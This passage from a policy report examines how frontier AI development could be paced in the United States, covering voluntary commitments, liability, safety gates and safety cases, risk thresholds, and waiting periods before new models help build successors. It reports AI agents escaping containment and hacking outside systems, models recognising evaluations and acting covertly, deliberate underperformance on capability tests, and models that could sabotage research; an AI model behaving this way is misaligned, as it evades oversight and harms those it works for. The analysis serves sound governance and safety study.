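Government purchasing could supply a threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. An agency could set a minimum score for those qualities and refuse to buy from any lab that falls short. But the memorandum also directs officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, and an agency that wants the newest model quickly is unlikely to reward a lab for holding it back.

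Companies know that officials who can't enforce a request under the order may have other powers. Suppose a new release earns Northgate $40 million a week, and officials ask for a delay. Northgate thinks that ignoring them carries a 50% chance of a three-week ban like Anthropic's, which would cost $120 million, so its expected loss is $60 million. Northgate therefore accepts a one-week delay, which costs $40 million, even though no written rule requires it, but refuses a two-week delay, which costs $80 million.

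But how long the lab waits depends on how likely it thinks officials are to impose a ban. If it puts the chance at 20%, the expected loss falls to $24 million and it won't wait even a week. The model's danger affects the calculation only through that guess. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, two weeks after the ban on Anthropic's models, is consistent with such caution, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

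Officials have so far applied this pressure mainly to releases and incidents. In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Such a warning puts little pressure on a lab that trains increasingly capable models without an incident.

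A company could leave the accord without legal penalty, but leaving would be embarrassing because the companies signed it in public at the White House. Few would need to leave, since a company that finds its internal standard inconvenient can weaken it and remain a signatory. In Europe, by contrast, a company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice still has to comply with the AI Act.

The administration believes investors will hold companies to their word. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. They are partly right, because a board that receives a bad audit and tells shareholders that all is well invites lawsuits. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company can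 disclose a great risk and still take it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, as Basu notes, warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning did not oblige the company to reduce those risks.

Ordinary liability covers more because it applies to harm to outsiders. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a California computer crime law and argue that it can't defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If they win, every lab will have a financial reason to contain its agents better. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and no company can pay for a catastrophe. If a company with assets of $1 trillion caused $5 trillion in damage, it could cover at most a fifth, so the threat of liability would still leave it less careful than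 the public would want.

The biggest change in the voluntary track may be that more people outside the labs will know what happens inside them, once the companies have hired auditors and the government's planned incident reporting system is running. Leaks also give outsiders some of this information. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report embarrassed OpenAI but came too late to prevent the breach. Publicity can hurt a company that ignored a warning, and perhaps make the next one more careful, but it can't set a limit in advance on how capable a model may become before work has to stop.

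Companies on the voluntary track are still constrained, and the government has already forced one of them to withdraw its models. But none of these pressures sets a threshold in advance, and they affect training and internal use least. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that an American lab still largely sets its own threshold for those two activities.

### The administration's case for the voluntary route

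Kupor mainly argues that rigid legislation would quickly become obsolete. He told Curi that the worst course would be to regulate on the assumption of "a static set of knowledge" and cause unintended consequences. AI companies have had the same trouble with their own rules. Anthropic amended its rewritten safety policy four times between February and July 2026. If Congress had written a test into law in 2023, it would probably be of little use for assessing the models of 2026.

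As with the companies' frameworks, this is a better argument against fixed tests than against a binding threshold. For hacking, Executive Order 14409 already separates whether the threshold can change from whether it is binding. The NSA's director can change the threshold without asking Congress, and only the consequences of crossing it are voluntary.

The voluntary route was also quick. Four months after Trump signed the order, the government had reviewed leading models from three companies. Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and that Trump opposed a federal law, so the realistic federal alternative in 2026 may have been no reviews at all rather than a well-designed statute. Companies may share more when officials can't use what they learn to block a release, though the ban in June makes that assurance less convincing.

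Trump added that outsiders struggle to get into such complex models, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The labs do understand their models better than anyone else, but OpenAI, which knew its own safeguards best, still misjudged them before its agents' second escape.

The administration also fears losing the race. Kupor said officials agree that "we need to win", and that Trump has instructed the task force not to create a bottleneck for innovation. They agree less about how to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and vice chair of the task force, are wary of slowing development. How officials treat a company's next model will depend on which side prevails, which the company can only guess.

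The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

### Separating the roles of rule-maker and judge

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists accepts the voluntary design and proposes two repairs. It objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a given model meets it. Because the process is classified, nobody outside it has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

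The first proposed fix would use federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already do classified work for the Defense Department, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal compares this to the government's approval of cloud computing services, where an outside assessor examines the product and an agency authorizes it. The extra step would take time, and a review lasts 30 days at most.

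This would make errors easier to catch. The centers would be independent of the labs but not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for their work. They could tell the NSA that its test was faulty, but they might be slower to say that it had set the threshold too high.

The second repair is to set criteria for choosing the trusted partners, which the order lacks. This matters because a company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own security flaws first. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, to publish criteria based on what an organization does. A small water utility could then see whether it qualifies and object if officials passed it over for a better-connected company.

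Under both repairs, a bad result would still lead only to a conversation with the developer. An assessor could report in detail that a model was too dangerous to release, but the order would give no one the power to block it. Proposals for safety gates would add that power.

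## Safety gates: stopping until a model is shown to be safe

A safety gate makes a lab stop development or release until it has shown that its model meets a safety standard. Companies' own if-then commitments leave that judgment to the company, but a gate lets someone outside the company say no. A gate also shifts the burden of proof to the lab. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, argues that frameworks built on tests for dangerous capabilities instead let labs continue until the risks have already appeared.

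### How a gate works

Suppose a regulator has set up a gate that applies to Northgate.

1. Northgate's newest model completes 60 of the 100 research tasks, which is the capability threshold the regulator has chosen.
2. Northgate submits a risk assessment, which estimates what could go wrong and how likely it is, or a safety case, which argues that the model is safe enough for a stated use.
3. An independent assessor looks for holes in the argument and runs tests of its own.
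4. If the assessor accepts the case, Northgate goes ahead under the conditions the case describes. If the assessor rejects it, Northgate gets a list of defects and stops the work.
5. Northgate fixes the defects and submits the case again. Work resumes when the assessor accepts it.

The repairs might take a week if the defect is a missing log, or years if nobody knows how to fix it.

Safety cases come from older industries. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early account of how to write them for advanced AI, notes that six industries in the UK use the method. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. So if Northgate's case covers use by 300 of its own researchers on a network without internet access, it doesn't show that the model is safe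 to sell to the public.

Northgate might claim in its safety case that the model can't cause a catastrophe while those researchers use it. It could support that with three narrower claims, each of which needs evidence: the model can't get out of its network, monitoring will catch it if it sabotages experiments, and thieves can't copy it. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, sort the technical evidence into what a model does, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. To check whether a developer can tell what is happening inside its models, they suggest a test with, say, 100 models that behave identically on the test inputs. The developer has trained some of them to ignore instructions when they infer that nobody is paying attention, and has to identify those with its tools. At the time, Wasil and colleagues thought research on models' internals had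 not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

Safety cases also suit AI less well than they suit reactors. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and modern AI systems have none of these.

### Gates on training, internal use and release

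A gate on training comes earliest, so it can prevent a dangerous model from existing. But the assessor has no finished model to test, so Northgate would have to argue from smaller models, its monitoring plans, and the security of the computers it will use. *Taking control* proposes such a gate, which would forbid development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has positive evidence of safety.

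A gate on internal use applies once the model exists but before the lab's staff start using it. The assessor can test the actual model, and Northgate can't yet have used it to build a successor. This gate most directly addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to enforce because a lab can start using a model internally without outsiders noticing.

The assessor has the most evidence at a gate on release, and a breach of the gate is easy to see. But this gate comes as late as the government's 30-day reviews, and by then a thief may already have copied the model.

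### What Amodei proposed in June and November

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a gate on release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

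OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, so a lab could fail the evaluation and still release its model.

In November, Amodei outlined principles for federal legislation that would move the gate earlier. In the passages that Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also carry out mandatory tests. The government could block releases, internal training and internal use if they "present an unacceptable risk to the public". A well-defined administrative process would govern these decisions to prevent "arbitrary,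 secretive judgement calls".

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. If an approved Northgate model hurt people because Northgate had been careless, the victims could still sue. Mowshowitz also quotes him as writing that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

Amodei calls the proposals an early outline, and they leave several parts of the decision rule open. Most obviously, he doesn't define an unacceptable risk, either with a number or with a list of capabilities. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's framework from June, refers instead to models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". An official could reasonably find a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe unacceptable without calling it significant.

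The outline also doesn't specify what happens while the government is deciding. Suppose Northgate submits its assessment on March 1 and the agency has not replied by May 1. Northgate has to wait if the law requires approval, but it can start training if the law only lets the agency block a training run. Amodei's wording is closer to a power to block, which would require the agency to show that the risk is unacceptable. In that case, his proposal would be weaker than a full safety gate.

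A law would also have to define a "new" frontier model. Labs update their models often, and Northgate could make twelve small improvements in a year, each too minor to count as a new model, that together amount to a new generation. Somebody would have to build the testing bodies too. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's proposal depends on threshold definitions and assessors that mostly don't exist yet. The same is true of Amodei's proposal.

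Lifland supports the power to block despite these gaps. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments, but he would rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A gate needs a level at which it applies and a standard for passing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways of setting them. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people.

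The same capability can carry very different risks depending on who has access to the model. If Northgate gives its model to 20 vetted laboratories, an attack is much less likely than if anyone can download it. A capability threshold is the same in both cases, so it may be too strict for one and too lax for the other. But testers can measure a capability far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack.

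Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators generally have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

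Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose an acceptable risk and then work backward to the level of capability that would exceed it. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and intelligence agencies think 200 people a year would attempt one. If a model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in a million, the added risk is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000, which is too high. If a weaker model raises it by 1 in 4 million, the added risk is 1 in 20,000, which is acceptable. The capability threshold therefore lies between the capabilities of the two models.

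Every number in a risk estimate is uncertain, because there is little data from past incidents and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk estimates should inform decisions but not settle them, and that decisions should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They still favor setting a risk limit before anyone estimates the risk.

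A fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. One suggested remedy is to split the estimate into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one. One assessor might estimate how likely an attacker is to acquire a pathogen, and another how likely the attacker is to release it successfully. Because nobody produces the final number alone, it is harder to steer it toward a pass.

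A limit must also specify the period and the set of models it covers. If a rule allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and labs have 20 such models in use, the combined yearly chance is about 1 in 500. AI regulators also have no agreed figure to copy from other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the level, since the public would bear the harm.

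### Who has to prove that the risk is low enough

Suppose the limit for Northgate's model is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Three experts examine the same evidence in the safety case and estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000. Nobody can show that any of them is wrong.

If the regulator has to prove that the risk is above the limit, Northgate goes ahead, because two of the three experts put it below. If Northgate has to prove that the risk is below the limit, it stops, because it can't rule out the estimate of 1 in 1,000.

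The rule has to specify how strong the proof of safety must be, as well as who must provide it. If Northgate only had to show that its model was more likely safe than not, the two favorable experts might be enough. The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. The middle estimate, 1 in 20,000, passes, but the average, about 1 in 2,800, fails because one high estimate outweighs two low ones. A company that could choose the method after seeing the estimates could pick the one that let its model pass.

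The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that wrongly approving a model can do far more harm than wrongly refusing it. Suppose a model would save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research but might cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. One expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, which amounts to 100. Stopping the model is right if the first expert is correct and wrong if the second is. But if stopping turns out to be wrong, the lab can restart the delayed research, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues think the margin of safety should be larger when the harm is bigger and harder to reverse.

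Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that their models' risks are below limits set by regulators, as in nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Their illustrative limit for widespread loss of control of AI is 1 in 100,000. They note that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10% to 25%. He now writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but a lab would need extraordinary evidence to get from his 2023 estimate to 1 in 100,000.

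Real estimates can differ by even more than those of Northgate's three experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap exists because the study counted events that kill a million people, while one of the tournaments counted only those that kill 800 million. If a law limits the chance of "catastrophe" without defining the word, the same model could pass or fail depending on the definition used.

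### How far assessors can trust the tests

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. All three companies have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

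The experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. It did not measure whether they think about being tested unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test, and less often when researchers added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behavior changes little when they say they are in a test.

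*SayDo* (2026), which tested how safely models control robots, offers mixed evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't. If a safety gate allowed unsafe actions in at most 30% of tasks, the model would pass if only the first group counted and fail if only the second did. The researchers nevertheless saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered refusing, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

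The worst case for a gate is a model that deliberately does badly on a capability test, because Northgate doesn't have to submit a safety case for a model that never reaches the threshold.

Assessors can report how recognizable each test is alongside its result, as Li and colleagues recommend, so that a good score on an obvious test counts for less. They can also refuse to rely on the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Under a strict gate, that refusal would have stopped the model. A safety case can also rely less on good behavior and more on barriers that would hold even if the model behaved badly, such as a network with no outside connection. OpenAI's two escapes in 2026 show that barriers need testing too.

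### Westover's objections to gates

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project thinks gates are the wrong way to slow AI at present. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he criticizes a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. He supports risk assessment, but he thinks the Hugging Face breach and other security failures already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe, so labs should slow down without waiting for a model to fail an assessment.

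He argues that even a magic box that could identify every dangerous deployment would not be enough, because deployment isn't the only danger. If a lab's security is poor, a hostile government could steal its models, or just the methods for building them, and use them without passing any gate. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this, because security would be part of the assessment before training starts. An assessor could refuse to let Northgate begin a large run until the lab could protect the results. But researchers discover many methods in small experiments that no gate would cover, and a thief could use those methods to build a model without stealing one.

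Westover also thinks gates act too late. He compares them to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than the driver expects. The obvious fix is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level. Suppose Northgate's models become dangerous when they can do 80 of the 100 research tasks, they gain 5 tasks a month, and it takes two months to detect a crossing and stop. The threshold should then be 70 or lower. If AI doubles the pace to 10 tasks a month, the threshold should be 60 or lower. So a margin can work only if regulators know roughly where the danger begins and how fast labs are approaching it.

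A gate that takes effect late also makes it harder to coordinate with other countries. A company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, and slowing down now would be more convincing because the company would be giving something up. If a gate halts development without warning, governments may have too little time to negotiate. Regulators could give more warning by publishing how close each lab is to the threshold. They could also set the threshold at a level that labs have already reached, such as Astra's cyber capabilities, so that the gate applies immediately.

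Gates could also discourage openness. If deploying a model or running it on a risky test could lead to a halt, a lab may do less of both, and the public would know less about what AI can do. Making tests mandatory would prevent labs from skipping them. If the gate also covered internal use, a lab would gain little by withholding a model from the public, since it would need a safety case either way.

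The objection about immature risk assessment is harder to answer. Westover believes nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors would have to rely on loose judgment under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on as before but "with a stamp of approval".

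A defender of gates can reply that if the developer bears the burden of proof, development halts whenever nobody can write a convincing case for safety. This is right in principle, but it requires assessors who can refuse a company worth a trillion dollars, perhaps for years, while its managers and some officials insist that the case is good enough. A law could make refusal easier by having the government choose and pay the assessors and by requiring them to publish their reasons, but it couldn't specify what a good argument looks like. *Taking control*, which favors gates, also admits that experts don't know how to demonstrate safety.

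Westover expects that a common standard for safety cases will be hard to write because the cases will be long and complicated. Regulators might then treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Amodei's June proposal allows blocking only for the four listed risks and calls for protection against political favoritism. A defender of safety gates can add that officials already have this kind of discretion, as the June ban on Anthropic's models showed, and that even an imperfect written standard would make favoritism easier to detect.

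His last objection is that a gate might stop a lab for too long, which could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first. He also fears that assessors will approve too much, and poor assessment can cause both errors. Suppose an assessor reviews 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A strict assessor might stop 9 of the dangerous models and 45 of the safe ones, while a lenient one might stop 4 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. Making the assessor stricter reduces one error but increases the other, whereas better tests could reduce both.

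Gates compare best with other ways of slowing down when the concern is stopping too long, because they tie the slowdown to danger. While the assessor holds back one model, Northgate can keep selling its older products, use them for medical research, and work on alignment. It also has a reason to invest in safety work, since doing that work better can end the halt sooner. A waiting period or a compute cap slows every lab it covers, however careful the lab is.

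Westover would accept this bluntness for now. Until researchers develop a science of risk assessment, he prefers limits that don't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, such as barring labs from using any model less than six months old for AI research. A government could combine the two approaches, using a fixed limit to slow every lab and a gate to stop any model whose developer can't show it is safe. If the assessors were too lenient, the fixed limit would still provide some extra time.

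## Waiting periods before a new model is used for AI research

A waiting period is a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to build its successors. The rule is based on time, so a lab has to wait whether or not anyone has judged the model dangerous. Amodei wants American law to require a waiting period, and compares it to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

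In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a principled way to draw a line between routine help from AI and full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period bases that line on the model's age. Northgate, the invented lab, could use a model as heavily as it liked in its research once the model's waiting period had ended.

### How a wait lengthens each generation

Suppose each of Northgate's models takes 60 days to build the next one, and the newest model does all the work. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 23%, to 74 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 150%, to 150 days. Northgate would complete about six generations a year without a wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and between two and three with a 90-day wait.

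The same wait slows research proportionally more when progress is faster. If better models cut the work from 60 days to 20, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 70% and a 90-day wait by 450%. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of the policy, because the fastest scenarios are also the riskiest. It adds that people who doubt that AI progress will accelerate sharply may accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

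But Northgate's staff would keep working during the wait, with the help of the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) say that waiting periods cause so little delay because the best model a lab may still use is only slightly behind the new one.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a wait doesn't reduce that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. Suppose Northgate's labor is 20% less productive with the old model than with the new one. Since 0.8^0.55 is about 0.88, research runs at 88% of full speed during the wait. Northgate does more than 12 days' worth of work in 14 days, so the wait lengthens the generation by about 3%, to a little under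 62 days, instead of by 23%. If the old model made labor only half as productive, the increase would be 7%.

With a 90-day wait and the 20% gap, Northgate would finish each model before it was allowed to use the previous one. It would always work with models one or two generations old, and each generation would take about 70 days, or 17% longer.

These results depend on how much the newest model contributes. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, which then explains part of the gain. If Tadepalli is right, a lab loses less by working with an older model.

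### The modelled delays

Two sets of estimates put numbers on the delay, both from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
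| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The later milestones slip further because a model that starts work late finishes its successor late, and the successor then has its own wait. Still, the total delays are far below what complete dependence on the newest model would produce, which is 16 weeks for eight 60-day generations with a 14-day wait each.

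Lifland reports medians from wide distributions and describes the uncertainty as high. The estimate for a 60 to 90 day wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A law that covered only large improvements would let labs use small ones immediately and would probably delay the milestones by less. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

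Amodei argued in September that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay them that long, and 126 days is only about a third of a year.

A waiting period also lets a lab test the model before the model works with its successor's code and data. The AI Futures Project points out that a lag postpones the point at which models can sabotage research or shape the next model to suit their own aims.

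### The versions on offer

Amodei proposes a legal wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Competition does give a reason for the gap, since only a law would also delay Anthropic's American rivals.

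The AI Futures Project wants a longer lag, and in the summer suggested nine months. With models arriving every two months, a nine-month lag would leave Northgate's researchers permanently four or five models behind.

A lag can also be based on a model's capability instead of its age. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, allow for a rule under which labs may use any AI no more capable than the ones they trained a given number of months ago. An advantage is that if Northgate builds a model that is easier to monitor but no more capable than last year's, it can use the new model immediately, whereas a rule based on age would make it keep using the older, less trustworthy one.

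The same post describes a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. A law could achieve something similar with a cut-off date. If labs could use only models that finished training before January 1, 2027, the rule would hardly matter that month, but by January 2028 their best permitted model would be at least a year old. The rule would therefore have most of its effect later, when models are more capable. It would also become harder for a country to maintain if a foreign rival had no such rule. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent freeze by one country would be feasible only at a fairly high level of capability.

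Another group of proposals ties research use to public release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, would let labs use only publicly released models in their research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capabilities index from late February to late September 2026. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. Without such a rule, Patel expects labs to keep their best models to themselves, because preparing a release slows their own research. Public use would show outsiders what the models can do and help developers find alignment failures.

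Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, since the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before recursive self-improvement. This is persuasive if the danger is that the model might escape or deceive its users, but weaker if the danger is misuse. A model that a determined stranger could trick into helping with a biological weapon may be quite safe for 200 vetted researchers to use. Patel's rule would also give a lab a reason to release models sooner, perhaps before its misuse filters were ready. Anthropic paused general releases in November for the sake of those filters, and under this rule the pause would also have kept its new models out of research.

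### When the clock starts and which models it covers

Amodei's proposal covers a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", but he doesn't define "significantly". Anthropic's experiment covers models that advance the frontier. Suppose the law defined a significant improvement as 5 points on some index, measured against the previous model. Northgate could then give its researchers a new model every month, each 2 points better than the last, and never have to wait.

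annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Northgate's third monthly update would then be 6 points above the reference model, and the rule would cover it. A developer who wrongly claims that the rule doesn't cover a model would pay a penalty. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, so that the rule doesn't burden harmless ones.

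Choosing when the waiting period starts is also a problem. Anthropic's 14 days start when training ends, but a lab often keeps adjusting a model after that. If every adjustment restarts the waiting period, even a bug fix adds a two-week delay. If adjustments never restart it, Northgate could declare a weak version finished, wait 14 days, and then train it much further.

In annawang's design, the waiting period applies to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The lab sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ends. The lab may keep training in the meantime, but further training changes the hash, so it can't substitute a better version partway through. The period would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that short tests miss, for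 instance in tasks that run for weeks or involve many agents.

A lab could file a new checkpoint every day. After the first ten days, it would always have one that was ten days old, so its researchers would experience a short, constant lag instead of repeated interruptions. The rule would still work, but someone would have to test many checkpoints, or most would wait ten days without being tested. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the decision.

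annawang would let the lab keep training the next version during the wait, partly because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission stopped training. Better methods would also accumulate during a training pause, and the lab could use them all at once when it resumed.

### What counts as research

During the wait, Northgate's new model may presumably answer customers' questions or help with payroll, but it is not allowed to design the next model. Many tasks fall between these, such as writing test questions that later become training data.

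In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) classify work as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The central cases are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from work it has classified as something else.

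Safety work is the most awkward case. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic still lets safety and security staff use a new model during the 14 days. This is sensible because the strongest model may be the best at finding flaws, including its own. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. annawang's exemption covers only safety testing. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. It thinks auditors could learn through some trial and error which activities count as AI research.

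Auditors would also have to find the activity first, because they can easily check dates only for the models and machines they know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking a delay on internal use requires verified accounts of a company's computing power, even though computing power isn't part of the rule. Northgate could keep perfect records for its main cluster while a copy of the new model ran experiments on unmonitored chips.

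### Speed limits on measured progress

A waiting period limits how soon a lab can use an improvement, but not how large the improvement can be. It may encourage larger ones. If Northgate wants to gain 40 points and must wait 90 days after each model, eight steps of 5 points require 720 days of waiting, while four steps of 10 points require 360. Bigger steps give testers less chance to notice a problem while it is small.

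*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes a speed limit, a broader idea than a waiting period, which allows only so much progress at a time. Leicht wants governments to prepare three types of pacing, namely speed limits, safety gates and limits on inputs such as computing power, and he would combine all three in sequence. A speed limit would in effect ban the strongest form of recursive self-improvement, because a lab whose models suddenly leapt ahead would break the limit, whatever the cause.

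Leicht separates waiting periods from safety legislation. Someone could oppose detailed safety requirements and still want AI to advance slowly enough for legislators and cyberdefenders to keep up. He suggests that even AI enthusiasts might prefer a speed limit to the crackdown that could follow if progress frightened politicians.

The speed is hard to measure. Suppose the limit is 5 points in six months, and a test measures a model's score to within 2 points. Northgate's old model scores 100 and its new one 105. If the errors are independent, the difference is 5 points, give or take 2.8 (the square root of 2² + 2²), so an inspector couldn't tell whether Northgate had kept to the limit. Waiting longer between measurements would help, because a lab moving at one and a half times the limit would exceed it by 10 points after two years but by only 2.5 after six months. However, a runaway acceleration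 could be over within those two years.

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring progress with a unified score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that labs can't prepare for. Even with a good index, a lab doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. Northgate would have to either test the model during training and stop at the limit, or finish training it and keep it out of use.

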